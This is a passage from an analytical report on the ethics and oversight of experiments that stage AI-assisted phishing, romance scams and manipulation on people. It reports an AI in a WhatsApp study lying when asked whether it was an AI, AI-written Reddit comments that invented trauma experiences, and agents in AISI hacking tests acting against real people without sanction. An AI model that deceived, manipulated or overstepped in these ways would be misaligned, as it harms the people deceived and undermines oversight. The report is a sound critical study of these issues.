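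AI can play a part in a scam without causing the loss. A scam worker who uses ChatGPT to improve a message might have got the same money with a clumsier one. The share of losses that AI causes could therefore be well below the share of scams that involve it, and possibly below 4%, or it could be far higher. Calculating it would require knowing how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI, which no complaint form can record.

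The average loss is also easy to misread. Complaints labelled as AI-related had an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 for all complaints. But much of the difference arises because investment fraud, where losses are largest, makes up a bigger share of the AI-related group. As in Braunschweig, the ratio shrinks when similar cases are compared. Among investment complaints, the AI-related average was about $145,000, compared with $118,500. Among romance complaints, the AI-related average was lower, at $30,400 compared with $40,100.

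Trends over time don't show how much of the effect is due to AI either. The FBI did not record the AI label before 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Total reported losses have risen every year since 2020, but they rose fastest before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. Since then, annual growth has been between 21% and 33%. Growth might have slowed even more without AI, or AI might have had little effect so far. Changes in the use of cryptocurrency, in policing and in people's willingness to report fraud also affect the totals.

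## May people be deceived for such a study?

In nearly every experiment on people described so far, the researchers hid something from the participants. The table compares what people in five studies had agreed to with what the researchers hid from them. In the eBay study, an early experiment that Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, users received a message that looked like another member's question about shipping. The link in the message led to the real eBay site, and the researchers learned only that someone had logged in.

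| Participants | What they had agreed to | What the researchers hid | What they learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana students | Nothing | The whole experiment | A debriefing email explained it |
| eBay users | Nothing | The whole experiment | Nothing |
| Campus recruits | Targeted marketing emails | That the emails imitated phishing and the team tracked clicks | A full debriefing |
| Braunschweig staff | Nothing, though the university announced phishing training | When the emails would come | An explanation after a click, and a message to everyone at the end |
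| WhatsApp volunteers | A study of online relationships, with some details withheld | That one partner was an AI | A debriefing, with the option to delete their data |

Some researchers think a study may deceive people without their prior consent when the risk is minimal, the knowledge matters and no honest method would work. Others would require people to agree beforehand, at least to being misled about something. A stricter view is that deception wrongs people even if they lose nothing, and also damages trust in universities, employers and public bodies.

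### Deceiving people without asking them

The first argument for going ahead without consent is that honest methods can undercount how often people are fooled. In the Indiana experiment, 503 students typed valid passwords into the fake site. Yet *Social Phishing* reports that nobody who posted on the researchers' blog admitted to having fallen for it, and many wrote that only a friend had. If people won't report their own mistakes, and a warning puts them on guard, researchers may have to stage an attack to find out how often it works. The people they deceive also belong to a group that criminals already target, so they stand to benefit from better defences.

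*ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (kc, 2009) quotes a 2007 paper in which Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson argue that a fake phishing attack does not harm people's welfare as long as researchers protect whatever information people reveal. They also deny that it violates anyone's rights. American regulations allow researchers to proceed without consent in some circumstances, and the right to know the truth, they write, "is not a recognized absolute right".

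Czybik and colleagues defend the Braunschweig study on similar grounds, appealing to beneficence, the principle that researchers should minimise harm and maximise benefit. They argue that they added little risk, because staff would have received fake phishing emails anyway and a person checked every tailored one. This defence works better for the emails than for the profiles, since the university's usual exercise would not have had an AI search the web for each employee and summarise the results. Appealing to beneficence also doesn't address the objection that staff weren't asked, because a study can do more good than harm and still be disrespectful to the people in it.

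If the value of the knowledge justifies the deception, deceiving people for a flawed study is harder to justify. Volunteers in the WhatsApp study were deceived, but the mismatched apps made it impossible to tell which partner was more persuasive on the last day. In the Indiana experiment, a coding error spoiled a third group. Its 260 students received a message that was addressed to someone else and appeared to come from the students themselves, and some took it for a virus. The researchers deceived more than a quarter of their 921 targets for a result they could not use as planned.

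Finn and Jakobsson also suggest that it may sometimes be kinder never to tell people. The eBay study took this approach. According to *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought* (2006), debriefing was considered the only part of the study that might hurt anyone, because people could feel embarrassed or wrongly conclude that the researchers had their passwords. On the blog of the internet research group CAIDA, kc replies that this argument defeats itself, because it defends a deception on the grounds that people would be upset to discover it.

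The reply is convincing if participants would be upset with the researchers. It is weaker if they would only be embarrassed by their own mistake, because embarrassment doesn't indicate that anyone wronged them. But researchers who never tell participants about the deception can't find out which reaction they would have.

### Agreeing to be misled

Under authorised deception, people learn in advance that researchers will mislead them about something, but not what. This resembles a drug trial in which patients agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo. Figueiredo and colleagues used this approach in their telephone experiment.

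People who know they will be tested may be on their guard. kc wants researchers to measure this effect instead of assuming that it ruins the study. People would probably change their online behaviour if they knew it would be studied for the next hour, but they might not keep that up for a year. Researchers could ask volunteers to accept a test at some unspecified time in the next 12 months, then compare those tested early with those tested late. kc adds that even an underestimate could be useful to policymakers.

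Some evidence from medicine is encouraging. Martin and Katz (2010) found that telling participants in a pain experiment to expect some deception did not reduce the placebo effect. Fraud is a harder case, because a warning about deception may directly affect how people respond to a scam, as the advice at the Dutch ministry did. Even so, researchers could learn a lot by comparing two groups that had both agreed to the same conditions.

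A more serious difficulty is how much the participants' agreement covers. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* says deception is generally unacceptable if participants might have declined had they known the study's true purpose. Most people who accept marketing emails for a study would probably also accept a harmless imitation of phishing. It is less clear that everyone who volunteered to chat with strangers for a week would have agreed to confide in a machine following a scammer's agenda. Researchers could reduce this problem by warning in the consent form that someone may lie about who they are, but many people would now guess that this meant an AI.

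Braunschweig's personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, had approved the compulsory training and the rule that nobody could withdraw from it. This gave employees some collective say, but a council can't know which of several thousand people would object to an AI-written profile of themselves.

### The case against deception even when nobody loses anything

Someone who thinks deception is wrong in itself can object to it without showing that a participant suffered. A deceived person acts on somebody else's plan while believing it is their own. If a volunteer confides in a friend who is really part of an experiment, the researchers have used that confidence for a purpose the volunteer did not choose. Akbulut and colleagues take a similar view of manipulation by AI.

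The objection is especially clear in one conversation from the WhatsApp study, in which a volunteer noticed how caring the partner's answers were and asked whether he was using AI to write them. The AI replied that he was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. The volunteers had agreed that the researchers could not disclose everything in advance, but agreeing to have facts withheld hardly amounts to agreeing to be lied to in answer to a direct question.

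The argument about trust is easier to test. Experimental economists generally forbid deception because they fear that participants who expect lies will stop believing instructions, which would harm other researchers' work. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) tested this by deceiving some participants in one experiment, telling them so, and later inviting participants to another. The deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. The psychologist Larry Christensen, however, reviewed earlier research in 1988 and concluded that participants generally did not mind being misled or feel harmed by it. But people who volunteer for psychology experiments may be more tolerant of deception than people who receive a fake email at work.

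A complete ban on deception would seriously hinder those trying to protect the public. They would have to rely on what people say they would do, which poorly predicted what Hofling's nurses did, while criminals would continue to learn what works on people. A ban would also treat a fake question about shipping the same as a week of false friendship. The false friendship is much more objectionable, because people reveal more about themselves and come to care about the person they think they are talking to.

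### What the rules require

American rules for research on people are based on the Belmont Report of 1979, which sets out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people make their own decisions and to protect those less able to do so. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits.

The Belmont Report permits incomplete disclosure if it is truly necessary, conceals no risk that is more than minimal, and comes with an adequate plan for debriefing participants where appropriate. Researchers must also distinguish disclosure that would invalidate a study from disclosure that would only inconvenience them.

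The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations for research that US federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an ethics review board may waive consent, or leave out parts of the usual consent process, if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or change.
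- If it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use that information in a form that hides people's identities.
- The waiver or change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Participants will receive additional relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The definition leaves room for argument, because daily life now includes fraud. If researchers can count crime as an ordinary risk, they can justify almost any harmless imitation of it.

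Brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree in advance are exempt from most of these requirements. If such an experiment involves deception, participants must know beforehand that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research", according to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*.

An advisory committee interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, in guidance published by the US health department (HHS, 2017). One of its examples resembles a romance scam. Students agree to be deceived and then use a simulated dating app, where a member of the research team poses as a potential date and rejects them. The committee would not exempt this study, because many students would probably feel shame or humiliation at both the rejection and the debriefing. Researchers could still ask a review board to approve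 it.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the expected value of a study justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, let participants withdraw their data, and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions. The code allows some research on job effectiveness within organisations without consent, provided that distress or harm is unlikely, nobody's employability is at risk and the data remain confidential.

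Computer scientists can turn to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adopts the Belmont principles and adds respect for law and the public interest. It also asks researchers to consider everyone their work might affect, including people who are not its subjects. In the Indiana study, these would include the people whose email addresses the researchers forged.

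### Applying the rules to two studies

The Common Rule's conditions for waiving or changing consent are a useful test of both the Braunschweig and WhatsApp studies, although neither was American.

| Condition | Braunschweig emails | WhatsApp conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Probably met. Staff already receive phishing, and the team did not link clicks to individuals. | Doubtful. People don't ordinarily spend a week chatting with someone who is following a scammer's agenda. |
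| Impracticable without the waiver or change | Partly met. The team could have recruited volunteers, but they might not have resembled the whole staff. | Met for the question of whether people trust an AI that they believe is human. |
| Identifiable information needed | Met for the tailored emails. | Mostly met. Partners had to exchange messages with real people, and the team anonymised the chats for analysis. |
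| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Disputed. Staff could not refuse the emails or the profiling. | Disputed. The AI lied to people who asked what it was. |
| Information afterwards | Met. | Met. |

According to Gressel and colleagues, the ethics board that approved the WhatsApp study accepted four reasons for the deception. The risks were no greater than in everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who they are talking to. Telling volunteers beforehand would have defeated the study's purpose, no honest alternative was feasible, and volunteers would be debriefed immediately and could delete their data. These reasons closely match the Common Rule, except that none separately addresses participants' rights and welfare.

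Neither study would qualify for the exemption, since the Braunschweig staff had not agreed to take part and the WhatsApp conversations lasted a week. Even a study that sent willing volunteers a single fake phishing email might not qualify, because the exemption excludes experiments that researchers have reason to think participants will find embarrassing. Embarrassment was one of the reasons for not debriefing the eBay users.

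The Braunschweig study also has a problem under the psychologists' code. The click data were anonymous, so Czybik and colleagues could not have removed one person's data on request. In a workplace test, protecting people from their employer is probably more important than letting them withdraw their data. It would have been better to let staff opt out of the profiling beforehand and receive only the generic email.

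### Complaints after the Indiana experiment

The Indiana researchers sent their debriefing message on 24 April 2005, the day the experiment ended. By 27 April, the blog had 440 posts, and the researchers closed it because of abusive comments. Some of these came from outsiders and were aimed at students who had complained.

*Social Phishing* describes most of the posts as supportive. The Indiana Daily Student's *'Phishing' experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study* (2005) reported that students had expressed anger and surprise in more than 200 posts. The two accounts are hard to compare, and the posts are a poor measure of what the participants thought, because a link on the technology site Slashdot had brought in readers from all over the country.

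Only 30 of the 1,731 people involved (1.7%) complained to the campus support centre, and seven asked the researchers to exclude them from the study. Feedback sent directly to the researchers was more negative than the blog, with 28 upset messages and at least 13 positive ones. More people were probably upset than complained, since complaining takes effort and might reveal that the person had been fooled.

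Critics called the experiment unethical, illegal and useless, and wanted the university to fire or expel the researchers. Some objected to the stress it caused near the end of the semester. Others said the review board should never have waived consent. The *Social Phishing* team's slides list one complaint, that the researchers "should have asked for my permission before attack", as a misunderstanding of the experiment. Asking individual students just before the attack would have spoiled the experiment, but a student could understand this and still think the researchers had no right to proceed.

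The people whose names appeared on the emails had a separate complaint. Friends contacted them about messages they had not sent, and some believed their computers were infected. They may have changed passwords and installed antivirus software for no reason.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

In a more recent case, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The comments appeared over several months in 2024 and 2025, and nobody on the forum knew that an AI had written them. Some of the accounts claimed personal experiences that the AI had invented, such as being a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers also used AI to guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

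The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after the researchers had collected their data, and told members in April 2025. The researchers replied that the subject was important, that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic, and that they had read every comment before posting it. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to formally publish what it had learned by deceiving the forum's members.

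The Zurich study is harder to defend than the Braunschweig study, even for someone who accepts deception without consent. OpenAI had already tested its models without deceiving anyone, by having them answer posts from the same forum and asking human evaluators to rate the replies outside Reddit. That method doesn't show whether the original poster would change their mind, but it could have answered much of the question. The Zurich experiment also didn't stop before the manipulation could take effect. People came to the forum to reconsider their real opinions, and some changed them after reading about experiences that never happened.

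The effect on trust could extend to people who never saw any of the comments. A forum like ChangeMyView depends on members believing that someone who describes a painful experience actually had it.

### False bonuses and a false Ebola case

Some of the most criticised phishing tests were security exercises that employers ran without any research purpose. In December 2020, the internet company GoDaddy sent staff an email promising a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded and learned two days later that they had failed a test. The company apologised. The following year, the British rail operator West Midlands Trains ran a phishing test that promised staff a payment for their work during the pandemic.

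In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent an email that falsely reported a case of Ebola on campus. The university's chief information security officer apologised and acknowledged that the message had caused unnecessary panic and could undermine trust in public health announcements.

Criminals use bonuses and disease scares, so an employer that avoids such subjects may underestimate how many people would click. But in these cases, stopping at the click did not prevent the harm, because the email itself caused disappointment or fear, even among people who never opened the link. An employee who later ignores a real health warning could also suffer much greater harm than any that occurred during the test.

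Researchers who add their experiments to workplace training face the same risk, especially if an AI chooses the subject of each email. A model with access to details of an employee's illness or bereavement might use them. Having a person check every message, as in Braunschweig, reduces this risk.

### Can debriefing undo the harm?

People may continue to hold a false belief after a debriefing tells them the truth. In an experiment that Ross, Lepper and Hubbard published in 1975, students tried to distinguish genuine suicide notes from fake ones and received scores that the researchers had made up. After the researchers explained that the scores were meaningless, students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs. A longer debriefing that also explained how such beliefs can persist generally eliminated the participants'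 false beliefs about themselves.

False beliefs also survived the debriefing in Indiana. Many students remained convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts, because they didn't know how easy it is to forge a sender's address. Others thought the researchers had copied their address books. A better explanation might have helped, but researchers can't tell from sending an email whether the reader has understood it. In the conspiracy experiment described earlier, the researchers did check, and they found that the corrective conversation reversed the beliefs the first conversation had created.

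Distress is different, because learning the truth may cause it. One volunteer had enjoyed talking to one of the WhatsApp partners and had pictured a lonely programmer who missed his parents. After learning in the debriefing that this partner was an AI, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

Gressel and colleagues report no adverse events, and they limited the study to a week partly to reduce the risk of emotional attachment. But only 22 people completed the study, so the true rate of adverse events could be as high as about 13%. The monitoring system also searched the WhatsApp messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm only during the conversations, so it could not detect sadness or humiliation that began with the debriefing.

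A short survey of every participant several weeks later would be better evidence than counting complaints or emergencies. It could cover whether they still felt upset, whether they trusted strangers or researchers less, and whether they would have agreed to take part had they known the truth. If most people who had formed a close friendship said they would not have agreed, it would be hard to justify repeating the study with another group.

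### Older and vulnerable people

Justice is a good reason to include older people. They report some of the largest losses to fraud, and defences tested only on students may not protect them. Excluding everyone above a certain age would also be patronising, since most older people are capable of deciding whether to join a study. The older Californians whom Heiding and Lermen tested had agreed to take part, but they did not know that the emails would imitate phishing.

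The argument for caution is also strong, particularly for people whose memory or judgement is impaired. In the study by Yu and colleagues, someone who remembered the fake agency's warning but forgot the debriefing could keep worrying about their pension. Someone who remembered only that the agency was fake might hang up on a genuine official.

Skurnik and colleagues (2005) found that repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. Other researchers have not always found this reversal, but relying on a single debriefing message would be unwise. The exemption for agreed deception also requires participants to be able to agree for themselves, so it does not cover people who need someone else to decide for them.

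Age is only one source of vulnerability. One criticism of the Indiana experiment was that it exploited students for everyone else's benefit. Employees may feel unable to object to a test their employer has approved. Loneliness is the greatest concern in studies of romance-baiting. Excluding lonely people makes the results less useful, but lonely participants may become more attached to an invented friend and find the debriefing more painful.

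A study that sends a single harmless email can reasonably include older people who can consent and have agreed to be misled. The case for including very isolated people in a study of long friendships with an AI is much weaker. Researchers could first try shorter conversations with people who have other friends and family to talk to, and find out how they feel several weeks after learning the truth.

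## Who should review these studies, and what should they require?

Someone other than the researchers approved or supervised each of the main studies of AI and fraud. Who did so depended mostly on where the researchers worked, not on how heavy a burden the study placed on participants.

| Study | Who approved or supervised it | What they were well placed to judge | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
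| Campus recruits | Review board at the lead author's university | Consent, the cover story and the use of personal data | The interests of other universities and of colleagues named in the profiles |
| WhatsApp volunteers | University review board | The deception and the plan for handling distress | What the AI would write |
| Braunschweig staff | Data-protection officers, security officer, administration and personnel council | Privacy, security and employees' rights | Whether the research justified the deception |
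| DeepMind participants | Internal committee chaired by independent academics | Tests of the company's newest models | Conflicts with the company's interests |
| Older Californians | Harvard's Committee on the Use of Human Subjects | The university researcher's dealings with volunteers | What the newsroom published about them |

### Approving a plan without seeing the messages

A university review board can refuse a study, demand changes or halt one that goes wrong. The board can usually read the script when a human actor deceives participants, but not when an AI writes each reply during the conversation. The WhatsApp agent had a persona and a daily agenda, but nobody knew beforehand what it would tell a volunteer who was upset or suspicious. So the board has to judge the limits on the agent and the plan for monitoring it.

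Boards may also see only part of a project. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the team needed approval only from the lead author's institution, because nobody else handled data that identified the recruits. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility for privacy but a poor one for deception, because recruits can feel tricked regardless of which co-authors saw their names. The team also does not name the organisation where it ran the study, so outsiders cannot ask that organisation about it.

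In Braunschweig, several bodies each examined part of the plan. The data-protection officers of both institutions approved the handling of personal data, and the security officer and the university's leadership reviewed the design. According to Czybik and colleagues, the personnel council approved the compulsory training, not the AI profiling in particular. The council also insisted that nobody be able to link clicks to individuals, because the employer might punish people for clicking. An academic board might not have pressed that point as hard. But no one was specifically assigned to ask whether the research was valuable enough to justify deceiving thousands of employees.

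DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee supervised the manipulation experiments. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as an internal board chaired by independent academics. An internal committee can examine confidential plans early, and an outside chair makes it harder for managers to push a study through. But the committee still belongs to the company whose model is being tested, which has an interest in quick approval and reassuring results.

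The test on older Californians combined academic research with journalism. Reuters reporters generated several dozen emails with chatbots and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive (Carrier Management, 2025, reprinting the Reuters investigation). Fred Heiding, then a research fellow at Harvard, sent them to the volunteers. A university committee can set conditions for its own researcher, but it has little control over a news organization. Heiding and Lermen describe one man who clicked, giving only his age and former profession. The Reuters report includes his name, where he lives and the story of his near miss with a real scam. He had agreed to an interview, but reviewers should still ask whether naming someone as an easy target could attract fraudsters.

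### Which studies escape the Common Rule

The Common Rule applies only to research with a link to a US federal agency, so it usually doesn't cover a chatbot study that a company pays for itself. It also doesn't cover most research abroad, unless US federal money supports it. An employer's phishing drill is generally not covered either, because the rule defines research as a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. Many universities apply similar standards to all their research by policy, and Maryland law requires them for all research on people in the state.

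A company's partnership with a university does not guarantee that an ethics board will review the study. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to see whether the emotional tone of what they read affected what they wrote. Cornell University's review board decided that it did not need to review its researcher's work, because he had access only to the results. Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, so neither that rule nor a university review protected the users.

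Czybik and colleagues say European institutions commonly have no review board of the American kind. Funders could fill some of this gap. The European Research Council helped fund both the Braunschweig study, which took place in Germany, and the WhatsApp study, whose lead researchers worked in India. The EU already reviews the ethics of projects it funds, so it could set the same conditions for staged scams wherever they take place. Those conditions would not apply to companies that fund their own studies.

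### Profiles built from public web pages

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers some studies that research rules do not. It protects personal data even when anyone can read them online. Researchers who compile a profile of someone must have a legal basis, should collect only the data they need, and must normally inform the person within a month. They may withhold that notice if it would seriously impair the research, but they must then protect the person's interests in other ways.

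Czybik and colleagues write that European privacy rules required the approval of both data-protection officers. Under the GDPR itself, such an officer advises the institution and monitors its compliance, but the institution remains responsible for the decision. The officer can strongly warn against a study but has no general veto. The officer's review also covers only data protection, so a study could pass it and still upset its participants.

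The Braunschweig team processed the profiles on its own servers and committed to deleting them after the study. It used local models partly because of the university's privacy requirements. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced better profiles, so protecting privacy probably weakened the simulated attack.

American research rules are less strict about public information, and the Common Rule exempts much research that only reuses it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* discusses the philosopher Ploug's objection that an AI can combine scattered public facts at a scale that reveals sensitive things about people. The team shares the concern but doubts that anyone can prevent such profiling without denying AI access to the internet. This may be true of profiling by criminals, but a review board can still restrict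 what a research tool searches for and keeps. The team's tool also recorded the names of people's colleagues, who had not signed up for the study.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative or deceptive uses of AI, including some that exploit a person's age or disability. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when the use causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

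This condition makes the stopping point matter legally as well as scientifically. A criminal who uses AI to empty pensioners' accounts would probably violate the ban, but a researcher whose link opens an explanatory page probably would not. A study that involves a week of false friendship is less clearly lawful, because serious psychological harm also counts.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* goes further and describes AI-enhanced phishing as a direct violation of the Act's guidelines, citing the provisions on subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and emotion recognition. The emotion recognition provision is a poor fit because it covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as faces and voices, not emails that play on emotions. The other two could apply to a real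 attack, depending on the harm.

The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It separately exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that tests an unreleased product on unsuspecting members of the public therefore cannot assume that the testing exemption applies.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, so it may lead to more experiments on people. The code does not cover how to treat volunteers, so it does not replace an ethics review. Experiments cannot directly measure the significant harm in Article 5, because no responsible board would let researchers cause it. Akbulut and colleagues chose small losses partly for this reason.

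### What a conference can do afterwards

USENIX Security, where Czybik and colleagues presented their study, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The Czybik paper therefore lists the groups the study could affect and explains why the staff could not withdraw. The conference also expects authors to share their materials or explain why they can't.

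These rules encourage researchers to plan carefully, because a study they can't publish is of little use to their careers. Reviewers with experience of phishing research may also notice a problem that a general ethics board missed. But they see the work only after the deception has happened. The Zurich team gave up formal publication only after its AI had misled people on Reddit. The threat of rejection also matters less to companies and newsrooms, which can publish their own results.

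### Safeguards while a study is running

The protections in the main studies address different harms, and most of them leave something uncovered.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening volunteers for severe distress (WhatsApp) | Making an existing crisis worse | Distress that begins during the study |
| Keyword alerts (WhatsApp) | Anxiety, harassment and self-harm | Distress that people express in other words |
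| Staff reading the chats twice a day (WhatsApp) | Problems that keywords do not catch | Harm in the hours between readings |
| Rules for pausing or ending chats (WhatsApp) | Continuing after a volunteer becomes distressed | Anything the monitoring fails to detect |
| Reading every AI email before sending it (Braunschweig) | Offensive or upsetting messages | Personal details that only the recipient would find painful |
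| Analysing clicks only in aggregate (Braunschweig) | Punishment or embarrassment at work | People who need individual follow-up |
| Compulsory quiz after the debriefing (DeepMind) | Leaving with false beliefs | Hurt feelings and lost trust |
| Withholding code (Braunschweig and WhatsApp) | Reuse by criminals | Prompts and methods that the paper describes |

Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp study had the most detailed plan for emergencies, which sorted alerts into mild, moderate and severe. A moderate alert would have paused both of the volunteer's chats and led to a phone call the same day, with an offer to withdraw. A severe one would have ended the session and sent the volunteer to campus counselling. The staff rehearsed a severe case before the study began, but no distress events occurred, so the plan was never tested in a real emergency. Its main weakness may be speed, because the agent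 answered within minutes and a harmful reply could reach a volunteer hours before a person read it.

Checking messages in advance is much easier for email than for live conversation. The Braunschweig researchers could read several thousand emails because each person received only one. In a live conversation, a human check on every reply would slow the agent and might reveal the deception. A second model could screen replies instead, with a person on call for doubtful cases. The review board would then examine the screening model's error rate.

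Some protections also conflict. Recording clicks anonymously shielded the Braunschweig staff from their employer, but it prevented the team from contacting anyone upset by an email. Czybik and colleagues warn against using their compromise as a general template. A trusted outsider could hold the key linking people to their results, so employees could withdraw or get help without identifying themselves to the university. This would create a new risk of leaks, and the personnel council might reasonably have refused this arrangement.

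### What researchers should publish

Other researchers need enough detail to check a study, but some of that detail could help a fraudster. Czybik and colleagues restrict their code to official security institutions and academics doing related research. Applicants must have an ethics review and accept a confidentiality agreement. Gressel and colleagues also withhold their code but may share it with verified researchers. Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments used invented funds and supplements, make their test protocols public.

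Withholding code offers limited protection if the paper explains how to rebuild the system. The Braunschweig paper includes the prompts for each step and describes the process as straightforward to implement. Heiding and Lermen publish an example prompt with the email it produced, and plan to release the code and data from their tests of chatbot safeguards. Working instructions help less capable criminals, though capable ones might manage without them. Most readers don't need the instructions to judge the results.

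The most useful information missing from these papers is often harmless to publish. The WhatsApp paper, for example, does not give the number of volunteers who agreed to both partners' requests. Readers need that number to test the difference in compliance, and it would not help criminals. Researchers could routinely release counts at every step, anonymised where groups are small, along with their questionnaires and debriefing texts. They could keep prompts, attack code and lists of effective messages under controlled access.

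Researchers should also report their findings to the companies whose models they used. Gressel and colleagues reported theirs to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. After Reuters told Google that Gemini had helped with a test scam, Google said it had retrained the chatbot. It declined to describe the changes, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well they address the problem.

### What a common standard could require

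No single approval route covers all the risks, so universities, companies and funders would benefit from a shared set of requirements. A sensible first requirement is that researchers should justify where they stop a study by explaining what they would lose by stopping one step earlier and what harm the extra step could cause. For the WhatsApp study, a board could have asked whether three days of conversation would have answered the same question as seven.

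Researchers should also show that a less deceptive design would fail. At present, they can often satisfy a review board by simply saying so. They could get better evidence from a small pilot in which they tell half of the volunteers that someone in the study may lie about who they are. If this warning barely changed trust and compliance, the main study could use the more honest consent form. The pilot would take time, and a small one could detect only a large effect, so this requirement makes more sense for a study that involves a week of conversation than for one that sends a single email.

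Researchers should also justify the number of people they deceive. Braunschweig sent AI-written spear-phishing emails to 3,310 staff. A standard power calculation suggests that, among staff with public profiles, about 580 people in each group would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference between tailored and generic emails. Comparing long profiles with short ones would have taken about 330 people in each profile-length band. Roughly 1,000 tailored emails could therefore have served both purposes. The researchers did not know beforehand how large these effects would be, so some surplus was prudent, but a board could have asked them to start with fewer people and add more only if necessary.

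Companies should need approval from people who do not depend on them. One option is a committee with a majority of outside members, the power to stop a study, and a duty to publish its reasons. American companies can also hire commercial review boards. These boards have a conflict of interest because clients can take their business elsewhere, so it would be important for them to publish their decisions too. The published versions could omit confidential product details.

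A review should cover bystanders as well as participants. Bystanders include colleagues whose names the AI collects, people it impersonates and organisations it imitates. For example, the human-written email to the campus recruits used the name of a well-known university. Using invented senders, as in Braunschweig, avoids impersonating a real friend or colleague. This may make the attack less realistic, but researchers can measure the loss of realism with volunteers who agree to let their names be used.

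Agents that can act on their own also put bystanders at risk. During hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A board should ask which people, websites and accounts an agent can reach, and who can cut it off immediately. The WhatsApp study already restricted its agent to text conversations, with no links, media or contact on other platforms.

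Finally, researchers should report adverse events in a common format, including distress that appears weeks after the debriefing. This would make it easier to pool results, which matters because most intensive studies are small. If 300 people took part without an adverse event, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 1%, compared with 13% for the WhatsApp study alone. Reaching 300 people would take about 14 studies the size of the WhatsApp study. A shared register could also record studies that researchers abandoned because participants became upset, which might otherwise never be published.

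### If review is too strict or too loose

Critics of strict review worry that only criminals will learn what works. Heiding and Lermen point out that attackers can test hundreds of combinations of models and messages on small groups within hours. Researchers who had to wait months for permission would also find it harder to keep up with new models. The main studies do not show that boards are blocking this work, since boards approved even a study that deceived people for a week. But studies that boards refused, or that researchers never proposed because they expected refusal, would have no published results, so the approved studies can't show how much review has kept researchers from learning.

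The opposite worry is that loose review would let researchers deceive huge numbers of people. The labour of writing personal messages used to limit how many people a researcher could deceive. At Braunschweig's three cents per email, a team could send a million emails for about $30,000. Even if each message did almost no harm, many such projects could make people doubt genuine invitations, surveys and warnings. If boards keep judging risk by comparison with everyday messaging, as the board for the WhatsApp study did, they will permit more deception as deception becomes more common online.

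Matching the level of review to the risks of the deception would address much of both worries. A board could approve a standard protocol for sending one harmless email to adults who have agreed to be misled, and let researchers reuse it quickly for each new model. Studies involving long friendships, people who have not consented, or agents with internet access would need a full review every time. Even under the quick procedure, researchers should first test each new model without human targets, because a board that approved the protocol for one model cannot know what the next one will write.
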